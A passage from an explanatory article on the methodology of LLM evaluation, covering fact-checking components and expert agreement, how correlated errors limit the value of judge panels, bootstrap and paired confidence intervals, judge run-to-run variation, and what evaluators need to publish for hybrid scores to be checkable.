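|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 54.8 | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Summaries for the public | 52.5 | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
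| Answers with sources | 38.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Answers from memory | 71.3 | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

On the three tasks with a source document, the unanimous vote differed from the experts' grades by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 38 for FActScore. Much of that advantage comes from the source documents, which FActScore didn't use. It checked facts against Wikipedia, which lacks most of the details in a new research article, so it rejected many facts that the article supported.

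NLI alone is a fairer comparison, and its scores were 2.7 points from the experts' on the same tasks. With only 20 graded texts per task, a one-point advantage could easily be chance. GPT-4o mini accepted every fact in the answers with sources, so the vote gave the same result as NLI on those answers. On answers from memory, the vote was 31 points too low because NLI was too strict, while FActScore was only 9 points too high.

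Afzal and colleagues conclude that the vote "correlates best" with the experts, but they report only averages and no correlation. A method can match an average while misjudging individual texts, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the solar cell answers. The researchers could settle this by calculating each method's correlation with the grades for the 80 texts.

### When a second component adds information

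A second component helps if it is often right where the first is wrong. Suppose one check gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 answers, and an evaluator adds one of three other checks:

| Second check | Both right | Only first right | Only second right | Both wrong | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Equally accurate, with unrelated errors | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 94% |
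| A coin toss | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% |

The copy adds nothing because it makes the same mistakes as the first check. The accurate check with unrelated errors makes agreement much more trustworthy, and the evaluator can send the 32 disagreements to a person. The coin adds nothing, even though its errors are also unrelated to those of the first check. A low correlation between two components is therefore evidence that they complement each other only if each also agrees with the experts.

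For ten answers, the coin is also the only check that is right, so counting the answers that at least one check gets right can be misleading. *Theoria* (2026) compared three ways of verifying solutions to problems, all about equally precise. Of the 15 problems on which at least one method failed, all three failed on only two. This is encouraging because each method was accurate on its own, but the evaluator still needs a way to decide which method to believe when they disagree.

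*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that replacing some of a judge's verdicts with those of another group of models improved accuracy more when the two made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 10 points where their errors overlapped least and by 3 where they overlapped most. The study compared only six such groups and two judges, so the pattern is tentative. Choosing models from different companies didn't ensure different errors, since a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

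A simple formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models, from seven companies, that labelled pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another set of sentence pairs, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%.

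By the same formula, three components whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 votes. But the formula treats all votes as equally good, so it would count three coin tosses as three full votes.

### How certain is a ranking?

A different set of 100 questions would give different scores. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap. A computer draws 100 questions at random with replacement from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the models' average scores. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an interval. *Chronologic* (2026) uses a two-part score and recalculates the combined score in every repetition, so the interval reflects the uncertainty in both parts. If the evaluator used the sample to set normalisation limits or weights, each repetition should recalculate those too.

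A comparison between models should keep their answers to each question together, because hard questions lower every model's score. In Hasan's study, Mistral-7B leads Llama-3 by 0.054. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives an interval for the lead from about zero to 0.11. If the models' scores on the same question also have a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison narrows the interval to between 0.015 and 0.093. The lead then looks real, because the interval excludes zero.

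Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how much pairing and averaging over repeated answers can help detect a difference between models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of the problems, the smallest detectable gap is about 11 percentage points with an unpaired comparison and 8 with a paired one. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

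The judge also adds uncertainty, because its verdicts can change between runs even at temperature zero, which should make a model's output repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini changed 7.9% of its verdicts between runs at this setting. If about 8% of the judge's ratings in the HFS rose from 3 to 5, a model's average score would rise by 0.008, twice GPT-4's lead over Gemini Pro.

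To measure this variation, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judge ten times on 200 answers per task. The 95% intervals for its judge-based metrics were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the usual gap between neighbouring models. The paper therefore recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers. Averaging repeated runs makes scores more stable but can't correct a judge that is always too lenient, a limit that *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) also notes in its study of essay grading.

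Some places in a ranking depend on both chance and the choice of weights. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which scores how well models adapt their tone to a prompt, the same four models ranked highest under every formula tried. The order of the top three changed with the formula, and their intervals overlapped heavily. Reporting those three as tied would be more accurate.

### What to publish

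Other people can recompute and check a hybrid score only if its designer publishes:

- **The values of every component for every answer**, before and after normalisation, along with the questions, answers and references.
- **The normalisation formula and its limits.** Without them, readers can't work out how much similarity counted in the HFS.
- **The weights, the rule of combination and the reason for both**, including any labelled answers used to fit them.
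- **The exact version of each model**, the judge's full prompt and settings, and which text the NLI model took as the premise.
- **What counts as true.** Liu and colleagues, who gave the Sherlock Holmes example, argue that an evaluation should also specify which source wins when two conflict, such as an old passage about masks and later advice.
- **The results of the tests against expert grades**, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model.
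- **Intervals and their sources.** Fiedler recommends stating whether they cover the choice of questions, the labelled sample, repeated judge runs or all three.
- **The ranking under other reasonable weights.**

Component values also let readers catch mistakes. In one part of *FActBench*'s results, GPT-4o mini accepted 25.4% of the facts in a set of answers and NLI accepted 77.7%, but the published "unanimous" score is 51.5%. A unanimous vote can't accept more facts than the stricter check, and 51.5% is about the average of the two. The scores that Afzal and colleagues compared with the experts' grades don't have this problem.

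Readers can test other weights for a weighted sum using only each model's average on each component. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that run an online shop, weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1. Changing these weights to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 moves GPT-5.6 Sol from sixth place to fifth, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, but leaves the top four in the same order. If a score applies a geometric mean or a veto to each answer, readers need the full data to recompute it.
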